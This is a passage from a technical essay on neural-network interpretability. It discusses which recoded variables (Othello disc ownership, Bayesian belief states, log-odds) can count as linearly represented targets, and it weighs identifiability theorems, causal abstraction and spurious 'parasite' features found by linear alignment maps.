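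The minimal statistic depends on how much of the future Y includes. Nanda and colleagues note that each move in the synthetic Othello games was a uniformly random choice among the legal ones. If Y is only the next move, the minimal statistic is therefore the list of legal moves, which doesn't distinguish between boards with the same list. If Y is the rest of the game, the statistic must capture much more of the board.

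### Counting the discs

Whether a player can move to a given empty square in Othello depends on at most 25 other squares, those in the same row, column or diagonals. If we know which of these hold the player's discs, which hold the opponent's and which are empty, we don't need to know the colours. Swapping black and white everywhere, including the player to move, leaves the legal moves unchanged for the rest of the game. If we know only the colours, we also need to know whose turn it is.

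So the mine/yours board seems to drop one bit that the task doesn't need, the turn. But if nobody has passed, the bit is still there. The game starts with four discs and every move adds one, so black is to move exactly when the number of discs is even. If oᵢ is 1 when square i is occupied and t is 1 when black is to move, then

t = 1 ⊕ o₁ ⊕ o₂ ⊕ … ⊕ o₆₄

The label "mine" on a single square doesn't specify the disc's colour, but all 64 labels together do, because anyone who has them can count the discs, work out whose turn it is and recover every colour. Someone with the whole black/white board can likewise work out the mine/yours labels. The two boards therefore contain the same information, so task relevance can't favour one over the other.

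Passes change this, because a player with no legal move has to pass, and the turn returns to the opponent without a disc being added. After one pass, white can be to move with an even number of discs on the board. Two positions could then have the same mine/yours board and the same future but opposite colours. If both are reachable, the minimal statistic merges them, and the mine/yours board drops one bit of information that the task doesn't need.

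Passes are also useful for testing the labels. Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" by whether the time step was odd or even, which gives it to the wrong player after a single pass. If the network represents what is relevant to the task, a probe trained on games without passes should follow whose turn it is in such positions, not whether the time step is odd or even.

Near the end of a game, a network could also discard most of the board without predicting any worse. When one empty square is left, it only has to predict whether a move there is legal, and a huge number of boards give the same answer. Discarding that information may be one reason why the Othello probes lose accuracy late in the game.

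### The same information in other coordinates

If T is a minimal sufficient statistic and φ is invertible, φ(T) is also minimal and sufficient. Conversely, any two minimal sufficient statistics are functions of each other. Task relevance therefore determines what information a target should contain, but not which coordinates it should use. For ten tosses of a coin, for example, the number of heads and its square are equally relevant.

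The triviality objection would apply again if training made a network discard everything the task doesn't need, so that its activations differed between two contexts only when the forecasts did. The activation vector would then itself be a minimal sufficient statistic. The identity recoding would make the task-relevant state exactly linear, and the minimality rule would have to allow that recoding. So the rule excludes renamed activations only because real networks keep superfluous information, and it would be weakest for a network that learned to compress its input perfectly.

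To fix the coordinates, we need something besides the information, such as the form in which the state enters the forecast.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, proposed coordinates of this kind and tested them on networks trained on artificial data from hidden Markov models. Each model has a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For each token x, a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that a model in state i emits x and moves to state j.

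Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state, but can assign each state a probability. This list of probabilities, a row vector η, is the belief state. When a new token x arrives, Bayes' rule changes it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The belief state is sufficient for the entire future. With three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The general shape, for any number of states, is a simplex.

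Probabilities are a principled choice here because the forecasts are linear in them. The denominator above is the probability that the next token is x, and it is a weighted sum of the entries of η. The probability of any longer sequence of tokens is also a weighted sum of these entries, with weights found by multiplying the tokens' matrices together. So if one belief lies halfway between two others, all its forecasts lie halfway between theirs.

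The prediction task also fixes the target's coordinates about as firmly as a linearity claim requires. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, so the choice of hidden states is partly arbitrary. But in a minimal model, where every direction of the belief vector affects some forecast, the beliefs and the full table of future probabilities are linear functions of each other. The beliefs of two minimal models of the same data therefore differ only by a linear map, so a linearity claim that is true for one is true for the other. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers trained on games of chance, describes a version without hidden states, in which the coordinates are the probabilities of a few chosen future events and every other future probability is a weighted sum of these.

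Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 activations per layer on a three-state process called Mess3, for which the beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal in the triangle. They fitted a linear probe, η = Wh + b, by ordinary regression. Its weighted sums reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004 at the last layer. The error was similar when they fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. The probe's error fell gradually as the transformer trained.

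A second process repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 when matched against distances between next-token probabilities. So the network kept information about tokens beyond the next one. Shai and colleagues found this match only when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. A close linear fit is much easier to get with 256 activations and only 36 beliefs, so the XOR result is weaker evidence for belief coordinates than the Mess3 fractal, which has far more points.

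A network can do the task without using these coordinates. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR process perfectly, although the belief states are not linear in its activations. That network and the trained one both have what the task requires, so it was an empirical discovery that training produced the linear version.

Belief states also don't settle whether Othello discs should be labelled by colour or as mine and yours. Shai and colleagues suggest that the belief states of a board game are its board states. A player who can see the whole board is certain of the position, so the belief vector is 1 for that position and 0 for every other. This is the one-hot code again, with an astronomical number of entries. Both kinds of label are linear functions of this vector, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Shai and colleagues point out that a network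 would have to compress the vector, but their theory does not yet determine how.

### Beliefs in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six language models with no special training. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters, written like "F Q V F Q", that a hidden Markov model had generated, and repeated this for 40 such processes. Most of the language models became good at predicting the next letter, and in the final quarter of each sequence linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 on held-out positions.

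For the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, each probe had 4,096 activations and only 1,000 training examples, so only the held-out score counts. Shuffled and random beliefs gave very low scores. But activations from sequences of independent random letters also predicted the process's beliefs surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes. A belief that depends only on the latest letter takes just two or three values, which are easy to fit. Balcells and colleagues therefore relied on how much more accurate the predictions were with sequences from the real process. They found this extra accuracy for most processes but not all.

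A further test checked whether the models represent only the next-letter probabilities. For two families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities or their logarithms did. For Mess3, beliefs and next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can distinguish them.

The evidence from more natural text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the hidden source had eight states and the text looked like ordinary prose. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49 for the beliefs. The state with the highest predicted probability was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer.

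### Logarithms at the output

At the output, the design of a language model favours different coordinates. Let ĥ be the activation vector at the last layer after normalization, and let uₐ be the network's output vector for token a. The network computes a score, or logit, uₐ·ĥ for every token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(a) = exp(uₐ·ĥ) / Σ_c exp(u_c·ĥ)

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens a and c:

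log [P(a) / P(c)] = (uₐ − u_c)·ĥ

The log-odds between any two tokens are therefore exactly linear in ĥ. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses this fact to compare open models with closed ones, and notes that individual log-probabilities, unlike differences between them, are not linear. The equation holds for every network with this output layer, including one with random weights, so the claim that such a network linearly encodes the log-odds of its own predictions is true by design. The claim becomes informative only if the predictions match the true probabilities of the data, which depends on training.

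So the same task gives us one reason to use probabilities as the coordinates, because forecasts are linear in them, and another to use log-odds, because the output layer is linear in those.

### One coin, two scales

Suppose that someone secretly picks coin A, which lands heads 80 per cent of the time, or coin B, which lands heads 20 per cent of the time, with equal probability. The person then tosses that coin repeatedly, and the network has to predict each toss. Let p be the probability that the coin is A. Each head multiplies the odds of A by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so if k is the number of heads minus the number of tails,

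log [p / (1 − p)] = k log 4

and the probability that the next toss will be heads is 0.2 + 0.6p.

| k | Probability of coin A | Log-odds of coin A | Probability of heads next | Log-odds of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.059 | −2.77 | 0.235 | −1.18 |
| −1 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.32 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.77 | 0.765 | 1.18 |

Each column determines all the others, so each is a minimal sufficient statistic, and there is a good reason to use each. The log-odds of coin A make evidence easy to add up, because every toss moves them by the same amount. The probability of coin A makes every forecast linear. The output layer needs the log-odds of heads.

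No single activation can be linear in both the probability and the log-odds of coin A. From k = 0 to k = 1 to k = 2, the log-odds rise by 1.39 each time, but the probability rises by 0.3 and then by 0.141. If one activation were linear in both, equal steps in the log-odds would produce equal steps in the probability. The log-odds that the next flip is heads aren't linear in either, since they rise by 0.75 and then by 0.42. A network with two or more activations could encode several of these quantities linearly at once, but the task doesn't require it to.

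As with n and log n, a high R² does not show whether a network uses probability or log-odds. A linear function of coin A's log-odds explains 98 per cent of the variance in its probability over the five rows of the table, and 91 per cent if k runs from −5 to 5 with each value counted once. The two scales are easy to tell apart only when the network is nearly certain, because the log-odds then keep growing while the probability barely changes.

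Mess3 has the same problem. Its published matrices imply that each next-token probability always lies between about 0.11 and 0.77. For evenly spaced probabilities in that range, a straight line explains 99 per cent of the variance of the log-odds. Shai and colleagues compared beliefs with next-token probabilities but not with their logarithms. Their fitting errors were small, which suggests that probabilities fit well, but a process with more extreme probabilities would be a better test.

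Balcells and colleagues compared the scales and found that linear probes recovered the beliefs, the next-letter probabilities and the logarithms of those probabilities about equally well. There is no exact linear map from the beliefs to the logarithms, so the success of one probe does not guarantee the success of the other. The researchers hypothesize that the models use the beliefs to compute the logarithms, and they supported this by changing the activations. Current evidence suggests that large language models can encode both scales, but linear decodability alone doesn't show that one of them is the "real" encoding.

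### Coordinates that change from layer to layer

In smaller networks, the coordinates change during the computation. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on Mess3. The attention step starts from the belief held with no context and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. Each step back in time shrinks the correction by a constant factor, which is 0.55 when the source moves to each of the two other states with probability 0.15. Bayesian updating is not a sum of separate corrections, so the activations after attention form a different fractal from the beliefs. The rest of the layer then turns this fractal into the belief fractal through a smooth nonlinear map.

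That second step works on each position separately, so all the information it needs to compute the beliefs is already present after attention. Whether the network "encodes the beliefs linearly" therefore depends on whether the researcher looks before or after one nonlinear step. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) mentions a similar division in transformers trained on constrained random walks, where one stage computes a sufficient statistic and another turns it into a forecast.

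A transformer can convert probabilities to logarithms. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) constructs a network that tracks the probabilities of several tasks. One block averages the tasks' forecasts, weighted by those probabilities, and the next approximates the logarithm of that average so that the softmax gives the right answer.

Normalization can change the scale too. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny networks on groups of three symbols, a cause and two effects in random order. The ideal learner's state consists of the symbols seen so far and the log-odds of the cause. If each effect agrees with the cause 80 per cent of the time, one effect raises the probability of the matching cause from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second that agrees raises it to 0.941, as two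 heads do in the coin example. They found a direction in the activations that carries the evidence about the cause, and the final normalization turns that evidence into an approximate probability.

The advice to use probabilities still leaves open which probabilities to use. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of 432 tokens. A joint belief assigns a probability to every combination of hidden states and varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs, one for each process, vary in only 10 dimensions in total. Both versions contain the same information because the processes are independent. Computing the separate beliefs from the joint one only requires adding probabilities, which is linear, but computing the joint belief from the separate ones requires multiplying them,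 which is nonlinear.

The trained network had 120 activations per layer, and about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of their variance. The joint belief would have needed 135 dimensions. A network with 480 activations, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results. So at least in the dimensions that account for most of the variance, the network linearly encodes the separate beliefs but not the joint belief.

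This weakens the argument for probabilities as the privileged scale. A token's probability here is the product of five probabilities, one from each process, so it isn't linear in the 10 coordinates the network learned. Its logarithm is a sum of five terms, each depending on one process, which suits the output layer. The network's coordinates seem to reflect the form of the forecast, and also the fact that the processes are independent and can be stored more compactly if kept separate.

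### What the data can identify

A separate branch of theory studies when data determine the coordinates of hidden variables. Its best-known problem, independent component analysis, is to recover independent sources from their mixtures, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, one can recover the sources up to their order and scale. One might hope independence also fixes the coordinates of task-relevant variables in a network.

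Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence does not identify the original variables when the mixing may be any invertible function. For two continuous measurements x₁ and x₂, let y₁ be the proportion of cases in which the first measurement is at most x₁. Among cases with the same x₁, let y₂ be the proportion in which the second is at most x₂. Whatever the value of y₁, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two are independent. Under mild conditions they also determine x₁ and x₂. This construction works for almost any data, and starting with x₂ instead generally gives a different pair. Free recoding can therefore produce independence as easily as it produces linearity for complete states.

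Locatello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about methods that try to separate the factors behind images without labels. They proved that for any set of independent continuous factors, infinitely many recodings mix all the factors together but leave their joint distribution unchanged. For example, if two independent standard Gaussian variables are the coordinates of a point, rotating each point about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin leaves the distribution unchanged, because the points are equally dense in every direction. But the new coordinates are not linear functions of the old ones. Without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data could show which pair is the true one.

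Prediction tasks give more to work with. In 2021, Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved that the output equation can fix the last layer up to a linear map. Suppose that two networks, both with d activations at the last layer, give exactly the same probabilities in every context. Then they also give the same log-odds. If vectors with a prime belong to the second network, then for every token a and a fixed reference token c,

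(uₐ − u_c)·ĥ = (u′ₐ − u′_c)·ĥ′

For d choices of the token a, the differences in brackets form the rows of the matrices L and L′, and the equations together become Lĥ = L′ĥ′. If both matrices are invertible, then ĥ = L⁻¹L′ĥ′, so each network's last layer is an invertible linear function of the other's.

The same equations also show that ĥ is a linear function of the token log-odds, since Lĥ is a list of them. Under these assumptions, a target is exactly linear at the last layer if and only if it is a weighted sum of next-token log-odds plus a constant. Training another network with the same predictions can't make any other target exactly linear there. This is a reason to use log-odds rather than probabilities as the coordinates, but only at the last layer.

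In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) went on to recover variables in the world. They assumed that each input comes from a point v on a sphere and that the points for class c follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around a centre μ_c. Its density is proportional to exp(κμ_c·v), where κ sets how tightly the points cluster. The log-odds between two equally common classes are then κ(μ_c − μ_e)·v, which is linear in v. An ideal classifier's log-odds are also linear in its last layer, so by the argument above, that layer is a linear function of v if the classes are varied enough.

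Language models meet the assumptions of these two theorems to very different degrees.

| Theorem | Assumption | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues | Softmax of inner products at the output | Hold to it by design |
| Roeder and colleagues | Enough tokens with independent output vectors | Plausibly meet it, with far more tokens than activations |
| Roeder and colleagues | Exactly equal predictions | Do not meet it |
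| Reizinger and colleagues | Continuous variables on a sphere generate the inputs | Doubtful for text |
| Reizinger and colleagues | Von Mises–Fisher scatter around varied class centres | No clear reason to expect it |
| Reizinger and colleagues | Different variables always give different inputs | Doubtful, since one text can fit several situations |
| Reizinger and colleagues | The best possible predictions | Meet it only approximately |

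The small networks have too few tokens to constrain every dimension of their activations. Mess3 has three tokens, which give at most two independent differences between output vectors, but the network has 64 activations. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens and 512 activations, so at most 59 dimensions affect its log-odds. The equations do not constrain the remaining dimensions, where a network could store beliefs, board states or anything else. In *All or None*, Marconato and colleagues (2024) studied networks without enough independent tokens and found conditions under which a linear property holds either in every network with the same predictions or in none.

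Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can make very similar predictions and still have dissimilar representations. The last layers of two well-trained language models therefore need not be even approximately linear functions of each other.

The assumption about scatter in Reizinger's theorem deserves the most suspicion, because it determines which coordinates the theorem recovers. If the points v have von Mises–Fisher scatter, a nonlinear recoding of v generally does not, so the theorem would recover v and not the recoding. Fixing a parameterization this way is legitimate, but someone has to show that the world contains variables with that distribution. Lee and colleagues consider such distributional assumptions hard to justify beyond the dataset at hand. They report that Reizinger's group could predict properties such as an object's size or position better than chance from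 the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers. That is encouraging, but much weaker than recovering the variables up to a linear map.

Later theory also suggests a logarithmic form. In *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), Liu and colleagues assume that discrete hidden concepts generate the text, and conclude that a language model's representations are approximately the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context, up to an invertible linear map. If their assumptions hold, a linear probe should fit a concept's log-probability better than its probability. Researchers could check this wherever they can compute both.

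All these results concern the last layer or the one next to it, while most linearity claims concern the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear encodings in middle layers, where the theory gives no guarantee, and they list the reason as an open problem. The theorems can't simply extend to those layers, because a network's predictions don't determine its middle-layer activations. One could apply any invertible nonlinear function to a middle layer's activations and have the next layer undo it first. If the network had a layer capable of this, every prediction would stay the same, but a target that had been linear in the middle layer might no longer be.

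## Causal use: admitting only targets that the network's computation acts on

Researchers can change the activations in a network's middle layer and see how its predictions change, even though the predictions don't determine the middle layers. Another possible rule, then, is to admit a recoded variable as a target only if changing it inside the network changes the output as expected for that variable. Philosophers arrived at a similar rule while arguing about what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

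### Does a rock run every program?

On one early view, an object runs a program if we can pair the object's physical states with the program's states so that the object goes through them in the right order. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts the objection by Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that such pairings are too easy to find. Both treated each state of a program as an undivided unit and placed very few requirements on the pairing.

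Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through the same sequence as the program. A longer program only needs a longer list of physical states, so by this standard almost anything runs almost any program. As in Newman's objection to Russell, the structure comes from how we pair the program's states with the physical ones.

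David Chalmers replied in his 1996 paper "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" In Geiger and colleagues' summary, he argues that a program's state should have several components. An object that runs the program must have suitable parts for these components, and the parts must affect one another as the program's rules prescribe.

A two-bit counter goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its right bit flips at every step, and its left bit flips whenever the right bit is 1. An object that runs this counter needs a part for each bit. If someone changed the right part from 1 to 0, the left part would have to stay the same at the next step. The list of rock states fails this test because it assigns no part of the rock to either bit and doesn't specify what the rock would do after such a change.

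The identity recoding resembles the list of rock states because it pairs whole input states with whole activation vectors. Chalmers's reply, applied to targets, requires that a variable have its own part of the activations and that changing this part have the right effect. "Mine" meets both conditions in Othello-GPT but not in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network, where editing the encoded board did not change the moves. The causal rule would therefore exclude "mine" for that network, although linear decodability alone would admit it.

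### Two circuits that answer every causal question alike

Geiger and colleagues define when an algorithm matches a network, using the framework of causal abstraction on which Sutter and colleagues based their experiments. A causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing a variable at 1. Let L be a detailed model, such as a neural network, and H a simpler one, such as a proposed algorithm. A map τ turns states of L into states of H, and a map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models match if, for every permitted intervention i,

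τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both sides must give the same state.

Their main example is the equality task from Sutter and colleagues' first experiment, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. XNOR, the opposite of XOR, gives 1 when two bits agree. With a₁ to a₄ as the inputs and c as the answer, one circuit, M, computes

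b₁ = XNOR(a₁, a₂), b₂ = XNOR(a₃, a₄), c = XNOR(b₁, b₂)

Another circuit, M\*, computes

d₁ = XNOR(a₁, a₂), d₂ = XNOR(XNOR(a₁, a₂), XNOR(a₃, a₄)), c = d₂

M\* computes the whole answer in d₂ and copies it to the output. It also records in d₁ whether the first pair matches, but the output doesn't depend on d₁.

Suppose we keep d₁ and replace d₂ with XNOR(d₁, d₂). Since XNOR(x, XNOR(x, y)) is always y, the new variable equals XNOR(a₃, a₄), which is b₂. This recoding loses no information and turns M\* into M. It also has the same form as the relabelling of the Othello board, because "mine" is the XNOR of a disc's colour and the player to move.

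If we may only fix variables at constants, the two circuits are easy to tell apart: fixing b₁ at 1 in M can reverse the answer, but fixing d₁ at 1 in M\* never does. The difference disappears if we also translate the intervention. If we fix d₁ at 1 and change the rule for d₂ to XNOR(a₃, a₄), the answer in M\* changes exactly as it does in M when we fix b₁ at 1.

Every one-to-one recoding of a causal model's variables predicts the same effect as the original model for every intervention, provided that we translate the interventions too. A causal test therefore can't reject any such recoding unless some rule limits which interventions are allowed, for example by forbidding rewriting d₂.

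The same holds for the Othello square with "mine" on one axis and the turn on the other. We can make a disc "mine" by setting the first axis to 1, whoever is to move. To make it black without changing the turn, we have to copy the turn onto the first axis, setting it to 1 when black is to move and 0 when white is. A researcher who permits only fixed settings along single axes will therefore admit "mine" and reject "black", while one who also permits copying will admit both. In a network with colour and turn on the axes, "black" would pass the stricter test and "mine" would fail.

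The stricter test is informative because a network can fail it. But setting a fixed value along one axis already intervenes on a linear feature, so the test assumes that directions are the right things to change and can't provide independent evidence for that assumption.

### Which recodings keep interventions simple

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, divide the coordinates of a learned representation into blocks and compute each high-level concept from one block. The only interventions they allow set one or more complete blocks to constant values. They prove that a recoding of the coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every such arrangement if and only if it makes an invertible change within each block and then reorders the coordinates. The blocks assigned to the concepts must move with the reordering.

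Their example of an unsafe recoding replaces two bits (x₁, x₂) with (y₁, y₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂). Fixing x₁ at 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting a bit to a constant. The old bit x₁ also depends on both new bits, so it no longer has a block of its own.

The theorem gives a causal reason to distinguish recoding a target alone from recoding it jointly with other variables. Recoding a target alone stays within its block, but a joint recoding, such as the one from colour to "mine", generally mixes blocks and can turn a simple intervention into a complicated one.

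However, a change within a block can be any invertible function, including a nonlinear one. Setting n to 50 is the same operation as setting log n to log 50, so a test that sets values can't show which of the two a network encodes linearly. Adding a fixed vector might distinguish them. If the same vector raised every number by 3, that would favour n, and if it doubled every number, that would favour log n. But that conclusion would depend on treating addition as the basic intervention.

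The blocks can also be arbitrarily large. If the whole activation vector forms a single block, every one-to-one recoding is safe, including the one that renames the activations as the target. The states are then undivided, as in Putnam's argument, so the theorem helps us choose targets only if we can justify the division into blocks.

Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks as given. They also point out that a recoding outside the safe class may still preserve a particular arrangement. Suppose the blocks are (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), and the concepts are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃ mixes the blocks, but x₃ cancels out of the first concept, which is still the XOR of the first two coordinates.

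In a small experiment, they trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on synthetic data. Four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. An edit to one block of the reference network transferred to each of these four with a normalized error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit. But the networks' design matched the process that generated the data, with two blocks of two coordinates each, so the experiment doesn't show that blocks in a language model would transfer this well.

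### Control, representation and generalization

Some translation between activations and variables seems unavoidable. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the equality task, earlier researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for b₁ and b₂. Rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough to reveal both variables. A rule that allowed only individual neurons or groups of neurons would have excluded them.

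But if any translation is allowed, every network implements every algorithm, under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that we can use even a contrived translation to work out how to control the network in principle, and to correctly predict what would happen if we changed any of the algorithm's variables. They keep the broad definition of implementation but accept that some true claims of implementation don't explain much.

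Earlier work by Harding gives three criteria for saying that a part of a network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if someone sets b₂ to 0 when the two objects in the second pair match, b₂ misrepresents the pair and the circuit gives the wrong answer.

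The renamed activations meet the first two criteria because they carry perfect information about themselves and the later layers use them. They also meet the third if errors caused by interventions count, since an experimenter can set an activation to 0.5 when the transcript would have made it 0.37. A stricter version would require that the network be able to misrepresent the target without an intervention. That would exclude the renamed activations, which are correct by definition, but not the ownership of a disc, which a network can encode as "mine" when it is really "yours".

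Even the stricter version leaves some freedom. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows M except that it treats one non-matching pair as matching. We can call this an error, or we can redefine the variable to count that pair as matching, so that the revised algorithm fits the network perfectly. Calling it an error means preferring a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. If we redefined the variable after every error, the network would define the target and could never get it wrong.

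They answer the triviality objection mainly by appealing to generalization. They find it hard to see what an explanation could provide beyond this kind of control if the network and the list of inputs are fixed. But researchers usually want to predict behaviour on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If she uses M, she should also solve it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the internal state we had matched to b₂ represents at most "same expression" rather than sameness in general.

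Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that linear maps work for language models. Huang and colleagues (2025) used only linear maps to locate causal variables, and these variables helped to predict how a model would behave on unusual versions of a task. In one task, a model has to say whether a price, which may be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, lies between two numbers. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps may be justified partly because they find variables "native to how the system works". They don't require linearity in general, though, and expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

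This seems a sensible standard for explanations, but it doesn't define a class of admissible targets. The renamed activations exist for every new input, and an algorithm identical to the network perfectly predicts the effect of changing them. That algorithm is a poor explanation because it is as complicated as the network. Geiger and colleagues ask for compact explanations, so their answer relies on simplicity as well as causation.

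### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones would at least exclude the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof, but *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can still find variables that the network doesn't use. In its thought experiment, a language model correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything, yet a linear map can make it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

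The trick depends on what a swap does to the activations. When one coordinate of a linear alignment map takes its value from a source run, the activations of the base run become

h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w

where r is the direction along which the map reads the coordinate and w is the direction along which the swap moves the activations. An invertible map requires only that ⟨r, w⟩ = 1, so the two directions can differ. We can let r be the gender neuron and let w be the gender neuron plus λ times a direction that controls verb number. Swapping "the man" for "the woman" then moves the activations by 2 along the useless neuron and by 2λ along the direction that controls the verb. With a large enough λ, "is" becomes "are".

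*Parasite Features* proves that a map like this exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs and a different direction controls the output, provided that the groups are compact enough that swapping two inputs from the same group doesn't change the output. Under these conditions, a causal test with free linear maps adds very little to linear decodability, because any cleanly separable bit can seem to control any output that has a steering direction. Rotations force r and w to be the same direction, but the paper proves a similar result for them under stricter conditions.

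The experiments used a class of maps only slightly larger than rotations. Each map rotated the activations and then applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best of these maps multiplied the odds of the verb form that the invented gender rule required by about 17, while the best rotation multiplied them by about 8. (The paper reports the logarithms of these factors, 2.83 and 2.03.) In GPT2-medium, rotations did at least as well as the larger class, so rotations may have found a spurious feature there too.

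Llama-3.1-8B is a more realistic case. It adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the carry variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Other researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly larger class of maps produced the expected changes.

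With the same method, the researchers could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, each with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds seven, so the original result no longer looked like a discovery. When they removed the two dimensions that their original map had found, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed two random dimensions. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the model never used the two dimensions. The model may also represent the carry in some other way, perhaps nonlinearly.

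Testing on new inputs didn't expose the problem. In another experiment, the model read a sentence describing an item with two adjectives, such as "impressive and rewarding", and then judged the sentiment. The researchers trained a map to make the item's topic control the judgement, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, swapping the topic made the target judgement about 37 times as likely relative to the other one. So the generalization that Geiger and colleagues ask for has to go beyond new words in the same sentence template.

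The positions of the unedited inputs better distinguished genuine agreement between subject and verb from the spurious variables. For genuine agreement, the singular and plural inputs lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs. For the spurious variables, both groups lay in one region where the output doesn't change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. A stricter causal rule could therefore require that the differences a target ordinarily makes in the activations be enough to change the output without a change along a second direction.

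This objection applies less to the Othello edits than to a map trained to produce the desired outputs. Nanda and colleagues edited the board with directions from a probe fitted only to the labels, so they did not search for a separate direction that would change the moves. *Parasite Features* speculates that a probe's direction might still steer an unrelated output by coincidence. Such a coincidence is hard to believe in Othello-GPT, because the predicted moves followed the edits so closely.

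### Measuring validity with a given map

A better measure of causal agreement might detect contrived variables. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten systems, including a gas, a predator–prey simulation and a microprocessor. For each system, they built a correct high-level explanation by hand, along with deliberately broken versions.

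They also designed six faults that are hard or impossible to notice without interventions. Interchange-intervention accuracy, the measure Sutter and colleagues used, detected only two of the six, and no measure without interventions detected the faults consistently. Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six, and for most systems about 30 interventions were enough. The causal abstraction error changes several variables at once and also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should have no effect if those parts are irrelevant. In one of the six tests, an omitted variable affected the result through an XOR, and versions of the measure that left the omitted parts alone did not detect the fault.

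In all these tests, the researchers supplied the map between the system and its explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "does not by itself prevent gerrymandered abstraction maps" complex enough to pass. They list three features of the measure that reduce this risk without removing it. Each low-level variable can belong to only one high-level variable, the test disturbs whatever the explanation omits, and it changes several variables together.

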